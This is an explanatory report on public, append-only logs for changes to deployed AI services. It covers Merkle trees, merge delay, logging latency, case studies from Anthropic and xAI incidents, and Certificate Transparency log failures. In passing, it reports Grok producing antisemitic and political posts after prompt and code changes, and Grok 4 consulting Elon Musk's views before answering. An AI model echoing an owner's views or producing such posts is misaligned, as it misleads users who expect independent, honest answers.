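# How soon changes to a deployed AI service must appear in a public log: merge delay, batching and emergency patches

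## What a configuration log records and which delays count

A configuration log is an append-only public record of changes to an AI service's prompts, filter settings, routing, software and model versions. Append-only means the operator can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones without leaving evidence that outsiders can find. Customers, researchers and regulators could use the log to look up the configuration in force when a chatbot gave a particular answer. They have to wait until the entry is visible, though, and a provider can release a change to users within minutes while the matching entry appears hours or days later.

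The technique comes from web security. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, a signed statement issued by a certificate authority. In 2011 attackers subverted the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and bogus certificates went out under its name, including one for Google (Educated Guesswork, blog post, *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*). In response, three Google engineers designed public logs of every certificate (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013, *Certificate Transparency*). The logs let a website's owner find out about a bad certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) treats the same construction as a general tool that can also be used for software updates and distributing encryption keys.

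### What a service runs besides its weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The deployed service also depends on other software and settings. The system prompt is text the provider places before every conversation. Input and output classifiers are smaller models that score a request or draft answer for, say, weapons content, and block it if the score passes a threshold. Routing rules send each request to a particular group of servers or version of the model. The inference engine is software that turns the model's arithmetic into instructions for the chips. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, put prompts, guardrail filters, routing, engines and quantisation in a single layer, separate from the training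 that produced the weights.

Answers depend on all of these parts, so an edit to any of them can change an answer. The model name identifies only one part. A new line in the system prompt gives the same weights different text to continue. With a lower classifier threshold, the model drafts the same answer but the user sees a refusal instead. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, so a rounding difference can change which fragment is chosen when the probabilities are close, and the rest of the answer depends on that fragment. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantised copy usually keeps the original's name although its numerical behaviour differs.

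The AI company Anthropic has documented several such cases in its own products. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added to the system prompt of its coding tool on 16 April 2026. The instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, two models scored 3% lower on one of them, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic had released the instruction with a new model, Opus 4.7, but it also affected people still using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, even though those models' names had not changed.

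Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that involved routing and engine changes. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A misconfigured server deployment also occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a rewrite of the code that picks the next word fragment exposed a compiler bug. Anthropic intended none of these effects and took weeks to trace them. When complaints spiked on 29 August, its engineers did not at first connect them with the load-balancing change.

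A configuration log would have included a dated entry for the load-balancing change, but somebody would still have had to work out that the change degraded answers. A list of dated edits would still help investigators, who lack one. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical service whose answers get worse during a fortnight in which its operator re-indexes a document store, tightens a filter and edits the system prompt. Nothing crashes and response times look normal, so without a record of which versions produced which response, the team may learn of the problem only from complaints.

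### How an append-only log works

The basic unit of a log is the entry. In a configuration log an entry might state that a named service changed a named setting, with the new value and a time. It can also hold just a hash of that information. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A provider can therefore log the hash of a secret filter rule today, publish the rule next month, and let anyone confirm that the two match. (For a setting with few plausible values, such as a threshold, the provider has to mix in a random number before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could hash every candidate value and see which one fits.)

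To tie all the entries together, the log operator arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree, in which every node above the bottom row is the hash of the two nodes below it. With four entries, e1 to e4, the tree looks like this:

```
             root
           /      \
        h12        h34
       /   \      /   \
     h1     h2  h3     h4
     |      |   |      |
     e1     e2  e3     e4
```

Laurie and colleagues define h1 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ e1) and h12 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h1 ‖ h2), where ‖ joins strings end to end. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an upper node as an entry. If the operator later alters e2, h2 changes, and so do h12 and the root. The root is thus a 32-byte summary of all the entries and their order.

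A checkpoint, which Certificate Transparency calls a signed tree head, is the operator's signed statement of the root and the number of entries at one moment. The signature stops the operator from later disowning the statement. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* advises clients to keep copies of old checkpoints, because if nobody had one, the operator could rebuild the whole tree around a tampered record.

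Two kinds of proof let people use checkpoints without downloading the whole log. An inclusion proof shows that an entry sits under a given checkpoint. For e4, the proof consists of h3 and h12. The checker hashes e4 to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Educated Guesswork calculates that a tree of some 3 million certificates, a day's output of one large authority, is about 22 levels deep and needs a proof of 600 to 700 bytes. A configuration log would have far fewer entries, so proof size would not slow it down.

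A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one. Suppose someone kept the checkpoint from when the log had three entries, and its root was the hash of h12 and h3. The proof that the four-entry log extends it consists of h12, h3 and h4. The checker rebuilds the old root from h12 and h3, then adds h4 to rebuild the new one. If both match the roots in the checkpoints, the first three entries are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order.

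These proofs don't establish that everyone is looking at the same log. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with an embarrassing entry and one without it, and show each to a different audience. To guard against this, outside parties called witnesses each remember the last checkpoint they saw, require a consistency proof for the next one, and countersign the new checkpoint if the proof holds. The specification *tlog cosignature* has clients require countersignatures from a quorum of witnesses before they rely on an inclusion proof, so an operator with two trees would have to get enough witnesses to countersign both.

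Monitors are outside parties that download the log and examine new entries, which witnesses do not read. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns log users not to rely on cryptographic checks alone, since an operator can log false information as easily as true information. It also explains that a monitor has to fetch every entry, even if it is interested in a single service, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned all the matching entries. Monitors need to read entries early to limit the damage when something goes wrong, though late reading still helps to reconstruct what happened. According to the cryptography engineer Valsorda, the whole scheme depends on the assumption that someone able to judge the entries will eventually look at them.

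The "able to judge" condition is hard to meet for AI configurations. A domain owner can recognise a certificate it never requested, but an outsider who reads that a threshold is now 0.70 cannot tell from the log whether the servers apply 0.70. The entry is the provider's claim, and the log ensures only that the provider cannot retract it unnoticed.

### The timeline of one change

Suppose a provider runs a classifier that scores each request from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be seeking help with malware, and blocks requests that score 0.80 or above. After a wave of misuse, staff lower the threshold to 0.70. The service now refuses requests that score between 0.70 and 0.80, which it used to answer.

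In an orderly release, staff approve the change and the release system submits an entry to the log. Rebuilding and signing the tree for each submission would be slow, so the log server immediately returns a signed promise to include the entry by a deadline. In Certificate Transparency, this promise is called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The provider then serves the new threshold to a small share of users and, if nothing breaks, to all of them. The log operator publishes a checkpoint that covers the entry, and a monitor downloads it. If the entry held only a hash, the provider publishes the hashed content later.

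The log's own rules do not enforce that order. In the invented timetable below, the provider released the change first and submitted it to the log two days later.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff approve the change | Monday 09:00 |
| First users get the new threshold | Monday 10:00 |
| All users get it | Monday 16:00 |
| Provider submits the entry | Wednesday 15:00 |
| Log server returns a signed promise | Wednesday 15:00 |
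| Log operator publishes a checkpoint that includes the entry | Thursday 09:00 |
| A monitor downloads the entry | Thursday 10:00 |
| Provider publishes the content behind the hash | Thursday 09:00, two weeks later |

Four delays follow from these times.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge delay | the log server signs its promise | a published checkpoint includes the entry | 18 hours |
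| Logging latency | the first user gets the change | outsiders can see the entry | 71 hours |
| Unlogged window | the first user gets the change | outsiders can see the entry, or the provider withdraws the change, if that is sooner | 71 hours |
| Disclosure delay | the hash is in the log | the provider publishes the content | 14 days |

The log has done nothing wrong here. Under the 24-hour limit customary in Certificate Transparency, a merge delay of 18 hours is within the rules. Users nevertheless met the new threshold for almost three days before anyone outside could see an entry for it. The arithmetic is simple:

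logging latency = (time of promise − time first served) + merge delay

which gives 53 + 18 = 71 hours. A maximum merge delay limits the second term and leaves the first one free. Had the provider submitted the entry on approval at 09:00 on Monday, the same log with the same merge delay would have made it visible at 03:00 on Tuesday, and logging latency would have been 17 hours. Had the provider also held the release until the entry was visible, latency would have been zero or negative and there would have been no unlogged window at all.

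This is less of a problem for certificates because, under the rules that Laurie and colleagues wrote, a browser must reject any certificate that comes without a valid promise. The promise therefore precedes the first accepted use, so the first term is never positive, and a certificate can be in use for at most the merge delay before it appears in the log. An ordinary chatbot app performs no such check. A rule for AI services that copied only the merge deadline would leave out the browser's refusal, which is the more important part.

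Both tables count an entry as merged only when the checkpoint is public, a point on which log operators have disagreed. Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, a thread on a policy mailing list for Certificate Transparency, considered what could happen if signing the checkpoint were enough. A log with a 24-hour limit could accept a certificate, sign a checkpoint one minute before the deadline, and withhold it for almost another day without breaking a rule, so the public would wait nearly 48 hours. Participants in the thread also discussed a log that publishes its checkpoints while the server that hands out the entries is down. Outsiders then know that something is in the log but cannot read it, so logging latency here runs until they can fetch both the checkpoint and the entries.

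Logging latency is longer than the unlogged window when a change is removed before it is logged. Anthropic deployed its verbosity instruction on 16 April 2026, removed it on 20 April and published the wording in a post on 23 April. Although that post was not a log entry, counting it as one gives a latency of seven days and an unlogged window of four. Snapshot logs record only the configuration in force at fixed times, so a weekly snapshot could miss a four-day prompt entirely.

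None of the four definitions includes the delay before a monitor fetches the entry, because that delay depends on the monitor, not on the provider or the log. In the example, it adds an hour. If nobody monitors the log, the delay continues until someone does.

### Public logs and internal audit trails

Many companies already keep records of what they deploy, which are easy to confuse with a public log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a thorough version, a chronological record that an organisation keeps of its own system, from the training data to incidents in service. This audit trail has event types for changes to the serving configuration and the rollout, and it stores approvals and waivers alongside them with the name of the person responsible. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so a later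 edit breaks the chain.

The hash chain alone protects better against a careless or dishonest employee than against the organisation. Whoever controls the entire file can rewrite an old record and recompute every hash after it, and an auditor who never saw the earlier version will find that the new one verifies. Ojewale and colleagues mention anchoring the trail in an outside timestamping or transparency service as an optional remedy. They also let organisations publish signed pointers to records and a few harmless fields while keeping the records private. This resembles a configuration log that publishes hashes first and content later, but with no deadline for either.

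Neither they nor Cesarano and Monperrus describe an AI provider that publicly logs its whole serving configuration. The nearest thing to it is a contract under which a provider would issue cryptographically bound snapshots of what it serves, which Cesarano and Monperrus leave to future work. Apple and WhatsApp publicly log one part of the configuration, the software for some of their AI servers.

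A public log shows when its operator signed a promise and when the checkpoint appeared, so anyone who saved both can calculate the merge delay. The time when the change first reached a user is in the provider's internal deployment records, so outsiders can calculate logging latency only if the provider includes that time in the log entry and somebody can check it.

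## How often AI services change what they serve

A log that publishes new entries once a day can keep up with a provider that changes its service once a month, but it would poorly suit one that makes several changes a day and withdraws some of them by evening. Outsiders can't be certain which description fits any frontier AI service, because there is no complete public count of changes for any of them. The evidence consists of companies' accounts of particular failures, their software version numbers and the system prompts that two of them publish.

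### From an edit to full traffic

A release starts when an engineer changes a piece of code, a sentence of the system prompt or a number in a settings file. A colleague reviews the change, and automated tests check that the software still works. For a language model, the provider also runs evaluations, which are sets of tasks with scored answers. The provider then releases the change to a small "canary" group of users, watches for errors and complaints, and expands the release in steps until it covers all traffic. If something goes wrong, the provider can roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model.

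Anthropic describes roughly this sequence for its Claude models, with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary groups. The time it takes varies a lot. Anthropic tested the April 2026 verbosity instruction for several weeks, but removed it immediately once a broader evaluation showed a drop in quality.

Some changes also take fewer steps to reach users than others. To release new software, engineers turn the source code into a runnable package, called a build, copy it to the servers and restart them a few at a time. In a configuration push, they leave the software running and change a value it reads, such as lowering a classifier threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. They often do this with feature flags, which are switches written into the code in advance that turn a behaviour on or off for chosen users. A push can take effect as soon as the servers read the new value, so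 most of the delay comes from review and testing, which the provider can skip.

A prompt change can reach users through a numbered software release or an edit to the live service. Anthropic removed the verbosity instruction from Claude Code, its coding tool, in a numbered release. At xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, an unauthorised edit in May 2025 changed the answers of Grok's reply bot on the social network X the same day. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the edit bypassed xAI's review process. If a release system submits log entries only after a reviewer approves a change, an edit that bypasses review reaches users without a log entry.

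Long testing doesn't guarantee that a change does what its makers intended. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from any session idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, so an honest log entry written on the day of release would have wrongly described a single deletion.

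The last steps of a rollout can also be slow. Anthropic began to release the fix for its misrouted requests on 4 September 2025, and finished on its own platform and Google's cloud service by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. For up to two weeks, some customers had the old routing while others had the new one. Customers could not tell from a log entry with a single date which routing had handled a given request, so the entry needs at least a start date, an end date and the platform.

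Anthropic's rollouts may become even slower. After the Claude Code failures, the company promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before wider release. Gradual rollout also means that fewer users encounter a change before its log entry appears.

### Commits, deployments and behaviour changes

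Figures on how often a company changes its software may count commits, deployments or behaviour changes. A commit is one saved edit in the archive where engineers keep every version of their files. A deployment puts software or settings into service. A behaviour change alters the answers users receive. One deployment can include many commits, and many deployments do not change the answers.

The August 2025 faults show how far apart these events can be. On 11 August, Anthropic's engineers merged a change that traced a numerical error to its root cause, but the rewrite meant to fix the error was not deployed until 26 August. The load-balancing change of 29 August did not alter the model or its prompt but still changed many users' answers, so counting prompt edits or model versions would have missed it.

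Claude Code's version numbers give a rough count of its deployments. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 and withdrew the verbosity instruction in version 2.1.116 on 20 April. If the company skipped no numbers, it issued 15 releases in ten days, or about three every two days. In its account of the same period, Anthropic describes three changes that users might have noticed in the answers: the bug fix, the new instruction and the withdrawal of that instruction. The true number may be higher, because the account covers only changes that Anthropic connected with complaints. Anthropic also says that "other prompt changes" made the instruction's effect worse, but it doesn't list them.

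The three harmful changes and their reversals make six dated behaviour changes in the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April, about one every eight days. This count covers only one product and excludes changes that caused no trouble.

How often a log must be updated therefore depends heavily on what gets an entry. A log with one entry per release would have had about 15 new entries for Claude Code in ten days, many probably of no interest to customers. A log with one entry per behaviour change would be much shorter, but somebody would have to decide in advance which releases will change behaviour. Anthropic's engineers considered the load-balancing change routine and would presumably have left it out.

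### Published prompt histories

System prompts have the best public record of any part of the configuration. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude web and mobile apps. The archive goes back to July 2024, according to software developer Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, counted the published prompts for each Claude model in two 2025 editions of its assessment of AI companies' safety practices. Together, the two lists contain 16 prompt texts for nine models, ranging from one for most models to four for Sonnet 3.5. The institute calls these updates, but its counts seem to include each model's first prompt, since it gives three for Opus 4 where Willison counts two updates. If so, nine of the 16 texts arrived with a new model and seven revised the prompt of a model already in service. The 16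 texts appeared over roughly 16 months, from July 2024 to autumn 2025, or about one a month.

The pace in early 2026 was similar. The Chinese edition of the archive, Anthropic's *系统提示词*, has entries dated 18 January, 5 February, 17 February and 16 April. The January entry revised Opus 4.5's prompt, and the other three came with new models. Launches can also be close together. Anthropic's *Release notes* list Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 nine days later, on 7 October. If Anthropic keeps writing a prompt for each new model, a busy launch period will produce several new prompts in a month.

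Some revisions to a system prompt matter much more than others. Anthropic's bolded additions in the January revision mostly told the model about new products, such as a browsing agent and a spreadsheet agent. By contrast, the prompt for the Fable 5.1 model, new in September 2026, had a long section forbidding the model to reproduce song lyrics or draw known characters. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declined to draw Sonic. He also noticed that the lyrics rule appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence. If he is right, a company can respond to an outside event with a new rule in production in less than a week or two.

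Willison's copy of Anthropic's prompt archive is about the closest thing yet to a monitor for an AI configuration. He turned the pages into a version history with one commit for each published revision, and a script checks for new prompts once a day. The script would miss a prompt that Anthropic published and withdrew between two checks. He back-dated the commits for older entries to match Anthropic's dates, which he had to take on trust. Anthropic's archive is an ordinary set of web pages, which the company rearranged in 2026. It has no signed checkpoints that would let a reader prove that an old entry is missing.

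xAI began to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after the edit of May 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that the repository covered Grok on its own site and on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI adds in front of requests from outside developers. In that last respect it went further than Anthropic's archive.

A service can change quickly during a crisis. In July 2025, xAI made at least four changes to Grok in under two weeks, affecting the prompt, the surrounding code and the model. According to PolitiFact, xAI updated the published prompt over the weekend of 4 July to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to allow politically incorrect claims. It updated the code behind the reply bot on 7 July and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. By 15 July it had also changed the new model's prompt, partly because Grok 4 had been searching for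 Elon Musk's views before giving its own opinion, as Willison (2025) noted from xAI's explanation.

Other large providers have no public prompt history from which to count changes. In its later 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute found no disclosure of system prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave and to include the system prompt. Chan explains in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that these specifications go to the EU's AI Office. Including a prompt in a report to a regulator does not, however, provide a dated history of changes.

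### Why the counts are a lower bound

Even Anthropic's archive covers only a small part of what Claude users receive. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The updates also don't apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. Claude Code has no such published history either, so the verbosity instruction became public only in a retrospective.

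Besides the core prompt, Claude receives a description of how to use each of its tools, and Anthropic's archive omits these descriptions. When Willison asked Claude in April 2026 to list its tools, it named 23, including web search and recipe display. An edit to the web search description could change when Claude searches the web without appearing in the published history.

Comparing two published prompts can give a false impression of what changed. Fable 5's prompt told the model to give an abusive user one warning and then allowed it to end the conversation. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such rule, and the automatic summary in Willison's collection recorded it as replaced. But when Willison asked the model, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and placed them in an unpublished block that Anthropic adds after the core prompt. A model's description of its own instructions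 is weak evidence, although Anthropic confirms that unpublished versions exist. Anthropic may have just moved the rule to the unpublished block.

The Opus 4.7 prompt also lists six reminders, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder", that Anthropic may insert into a conversation when a classifier flags a user's message or some other condition is met. The prompt doesn't include their full text or the scores that trigger them. Anthropic could make the model far more cautious by changing a trigger, without changing the published prompt.

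xAI's repository had a gap of a different sort. The company's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 quoted an instruction about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison looked for that sentence in the history of published prompts and didn't find it. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to publish them automatically whenever it deployed new ones. Automatic publication of the prompt file might still not have been enough, because xAI attributed the failure to old instructions that a code update had brought back. To catch those, a log would have to record the complete text that reaches the model after all the code has run.

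A count can also miss revisions. Willison (2025) quoted a passage that Anthropic added to the Haiku 4.5 prompt on 19 November 2025, but his September 2026 description of the Haiku 4.5 page mentions only the versions of 15 October and 18 January. He may just have left out the November version. A reader who relied on the later description would still count one revision instead of two.

Both companies' histories contain only prompts. They don't cover classifier thresholds, routing rules, inference engines or quantisation, so none of Anthropic's three faults of August 2025 would have appeared in its archive.

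### When changes went live and when the public heard

Companies' accounts of failures are the only public source that shows both when a change was made and when it was reversed. They are a skewed sample because companies rarely write up a change that nobody complained about. The table lists eight changes from 2025 and 2026.

| Change | Went live | Who received it | Reversed or fixed | When the company explained it |
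|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: prompt edit on a political topic | 14 May 2025, about 03:15 Pacific time | People using the reply bot on X | Behaviour lasted a few hours | Night of 15 May |
| Grok: code update that revived old instructions | 7 July 2025, about 23:00 Pacific time | People using the reply bot on X | xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours | Partly on 9 July, fully by the following week |
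| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Fix began 4 September, finished 18 September | By 9 September, in detail on 17 September |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | A small share of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 users | 2 September | In detail on 17 September |
| Claude: faulty choice of word fragments | 26 August 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | By 9 September, in detail on 17 September |
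| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 users who kept the default | 7 April | At release, inside the product |
| Claude Code: repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code: verbosity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 users | 20 April | 23 April |

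The May times for Grok come from xAI's statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. xAI did not give a time for the reversal. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the behaviour lasted a few hours. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, some users could apparently still provoke it after xAI announced the reversal.

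The cause of the July failure was less clear at first. Musk wrote on 9 July that the bot had been too compliant with users' prompts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the team later blamed the code update and gave the time of the update. Chan later attributed the episode to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which doesn't match the team's account. A dated log of both code and prompts would have helped to establish the cause.

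For the Claude faults of 2025, the share of requests understates how many people noticed. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some fared much worse than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. The fault's reach also varied widely depending on where customers bought access. On Amazon's platform, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

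Anthropic disclosed these faults in stages. By 9 September, a status notice quoted by Willison (2025) gave dates for the routing fault and the Haiku 3.5 fault and described both as resolved, with fixes rolled out, but Anthropic later wrote that the routing fix reached all of its own platform only by 16 September. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), and on 17 September it published the full postmortem. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the faulty choice of word fragments, while the earlier notice gives only 26 August.

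In seven of the eight cases, the company had at least begun to reverse the change before it explained the cause. The exception was the lower reasoning default of March 2026, which Anthropic announced to Claude Code users in a dialog box at release. Users began complaining soon afterwards and could connect the drop in quality with a setting they knew about. Anthropic still took 34 days to reverse the change, mainly because it first tried to make the setting easier to find and change, but most users kept the lower default.

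## Certificate Transparency's maximum merge delay

AI companies decide when to tell the public about a change. By contrast, once the operator of a Certificate Transparency log has signed a promise to include a certificate, it must add the certificate to the log within the maximum merge delay (MMD). The limit is usually 24 hours, a compromise between certificate authorities, which did not want to wait for the logs, and log operators, which needed time to synchronize several copies of a log.

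### Why logs sign promises

Laurie and colleagues originally planned to put an inclusion proof in every certificate so that a browser could immediately confirm that the certificate was in a log. A certificate authority would have submitted the certificate, waited for the log to add it to its tree, and copied the proof into the certificate before giving it to the website.

The wait could have been long because all copies of a log must agree on the order of the entries before the log can sign a new tree. The operator runs copies in several places so that the log keeps working when a data centre fails. The copies usually agree quickly, but a network or server outage could delay agreement for hours or even days, and the authority could not issue the certificate in the meantime.

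Certificate authorities found this wait unacceptable. According to the second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, if a log signed one tree a day, a website would wait 12 hours on average and 24 at worst for a certificate that authorities normally issue in seconds. The owner of a new site might put up with that, but a day's wait would be an emergency for a busy site that had let its certificate expire.

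The signed promise removed the wait. A server can produce a signature in under a millisecond, although the log should first save the certificate in more than one data centre so that it doesn't lose something it has promised to publish. Saving copies is much faster than agreeing on an order, which the log can do later. Laurie and colleagues included both the promise and the deadline in the draft they published in October 2012.

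In 2014 the designers were still deciding how long the deadline should be. Monitors wanted it short, because a log helping a dishonest authority would presumably delay the entry as long as it could. Operators wanted enough time to bring their copies into agreement, perhaps even after a software error. Laurie and colleagues expected a deadline of between some hours and a couple of days. Apple and Chrome later set limits in their rules for the logs they accept. Both allow at most 24 hours for logs of the original design, and Apple allows one minute for a newer design.

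### From submission to audit

RFC 6962 (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the original design. RFCs are the numbered documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced RFC 6962, but Educated Guesswork reported no known implementations of the new version as of late 2023. Under the 2013 rules, a certificate goes through six steps.

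1. The authority prepares a precertificate, which has all the information of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It needs this draft because the final certificate will contain the log's promise, and the log has to see what it is promising to publish.
2. The authority submits the precertificate. The log checks that the signatures lead back to an authority it recognises, which keeps out spam, and stores the whole chain of signatures so that the authority cannot escape blame later.
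3. The log immediately returns a signed promise. The signature covers the contents of the certificate and a time in milliseconds.
4. The authority puts the promise inside the final certificate and delivers it to the website, which can use it at once.
5. At intervals, the log adds its waiting entries to the tree and signs a new checkpoint. It must include each entry within the MMD, counted from the time in the promise.
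6. An auditor who has seen the certificate asks the log for an inclusion proof. Every checkpoint dated later than the promise plus the MMD has to cover the entry.

For example, if a log with a 24-hour MMD signs a promise at 09:00 on Monday, a checkpoint dated 09:01 on Tuesday must cover the certificate. If the log cannot prove that it does, or the certificate is missing from monitors' copies of the tree, the auditor has evidence, signed by the log, of a breach.

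RFC 6962 sets no value for the MMD and leaves each log's operator to state one. It does require a log to supply, at any time, a checkpoint no older than its MMD. A log that has received nothing new signs the old root again with the current time, so monitors can tell that it is still running.

### What browsers check on connection

A browser checks that each promise that comes with a certificate has a valid signature from a log the browser recognises. Laurie and colleagues also tell browsers to reject any promise dated in the future. The browser maker decides how many promises a certificate needs. At the end of 2023, Chrome required promises from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and it accepted logs from six operators.

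A website can fail to load if something is wrong with its promises. Andrew Ayer, who founded the log-monitoring company SSLMate, describes an example in *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)*. Certificates that GoDaddy issued during 22 hours of 30 May 2025 could make Safari warn visitors that the connection was not private.

When a browser connects to a site, it doesn't check that the site's certificate is in a log. The certificate may not be there yet on the first day. After that, the browser could ask for an inclusion proof, but the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Laurie and colleagues had also ruled out any extra request while a page loads, because in their experience such requests are slow and sometimes fail. RFC 6962 therefore leaves this check to auditors, who need to do it only once per certificate and can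 do it later.

Chrome does some of this auditing itself. When Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns about dangerous sites, is on its default setting, Chrome picks a small share of connections and looks up their promises with Google without revealing exactly which one it is checking. If Google should have a record of the promise but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. Chrome doesn't run this check for users who have turned Safe Browsing off. An attacker could also evade it by using a bad certificate rarely, or by blocking the victim's access to Google afterwards.

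If an authority and enough logs colluded, they could also put a recent time on every promise. The browser would then see only certificates too new for the log to have merged, so demanding inclusion proofs for older ones would not help. Educated Guesswork argues that browsers therefore largely trust the logs to merge certificates as promised. The 2013 specification described the logs as untrusted, but the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of its replacement, accepts that each log has to be treated as a trusted third party.

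### What happens when a log breaks its promise

The maximum merge delay limits how long an honest log operator can leave a bad certificate out of public view. It also gives auditors a date after which a missing entry is a fault. Without that deadline, an operator could always claim that the entry was still waiting to be added.

But a log can sign a promise to publish a certificate and then lose it. Browsers will keep accepting that certificate for the weeks or months until it expires, although it never appears in the log. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025. In six of them, logs failed to publish certificates they had promised to include. Ayer classed all six as fatal to the log, and five cases of late merging as nonfatal. In the talk's abstract, he blames such failures on innocent operational mistakes, although the designers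 built the checks to catch malicious logs.

Apple still gives some weight to promises that a failed log issued before its retirement date. If browsers ignored all of those promises, certificates that relied on the log could stop working through no fault of the websites. The main protection against a failed log is that each certificate carries promises from at least two logs, so monitors can still find the certificate unless every one of those logs fails to publish it.

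### The Sabre 2025h1 case

Sabre 2025h1, run by the certificate authority Sectigo, was a log for certificates that expired in the first half of 2025. On 21 October 2024, Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, reported that the log was merging entries about 28 hours after their timestamps. His example was an entry stamped 11:51 UTC on 20 October, under a checkpoint signed at 15:48 the next day, which meant the log had missed its deadline by almost four hours. Ayer's monitor had first detected the problem about 18 hours before his report, when the delay was about 26 hours.

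Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team replied within ten minutes that Google's systems had detected it too. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, stopped submitting to the log. Sectigo blocked all new submissions at about 17:10 UTC. It cleared the backlog and reopened the log at 07:54 on 23 October, almost 39 hours after the block began.

Sectigo had learned of the breach from Ayer's email. Its systems were recording the delay but had no effective alarm. Sectigo suspected the extra load came from certificates valid for 90 days, since those issued from 3 October expired in 2025 and so belonged in this log. The log's database could not keep up. Sectigo gave the log more resources, but by 31 October the delay had climbed back to about 13.5 hours, and DeBlasio warned it could pass 24 hours again within days.

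The log missed its deadline at least twice more. DeBlasio (2025), in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*, reported several hundred late certificates in early February, and Sectigo again blocked submissions for about two days while the log caught up. In late March, the log exceeded the MMD for another 28 hours. The load then moved to the log for the second half of the year, as new 90-day certificates began to expire after June. Sectigo planned to replace the slow database in new logs. Until then, it preferred limiting submissions more strictly to risking another breach. In these exchanges, Chrome's team asked for repairs and explanations but did not announce that it would remove the log.

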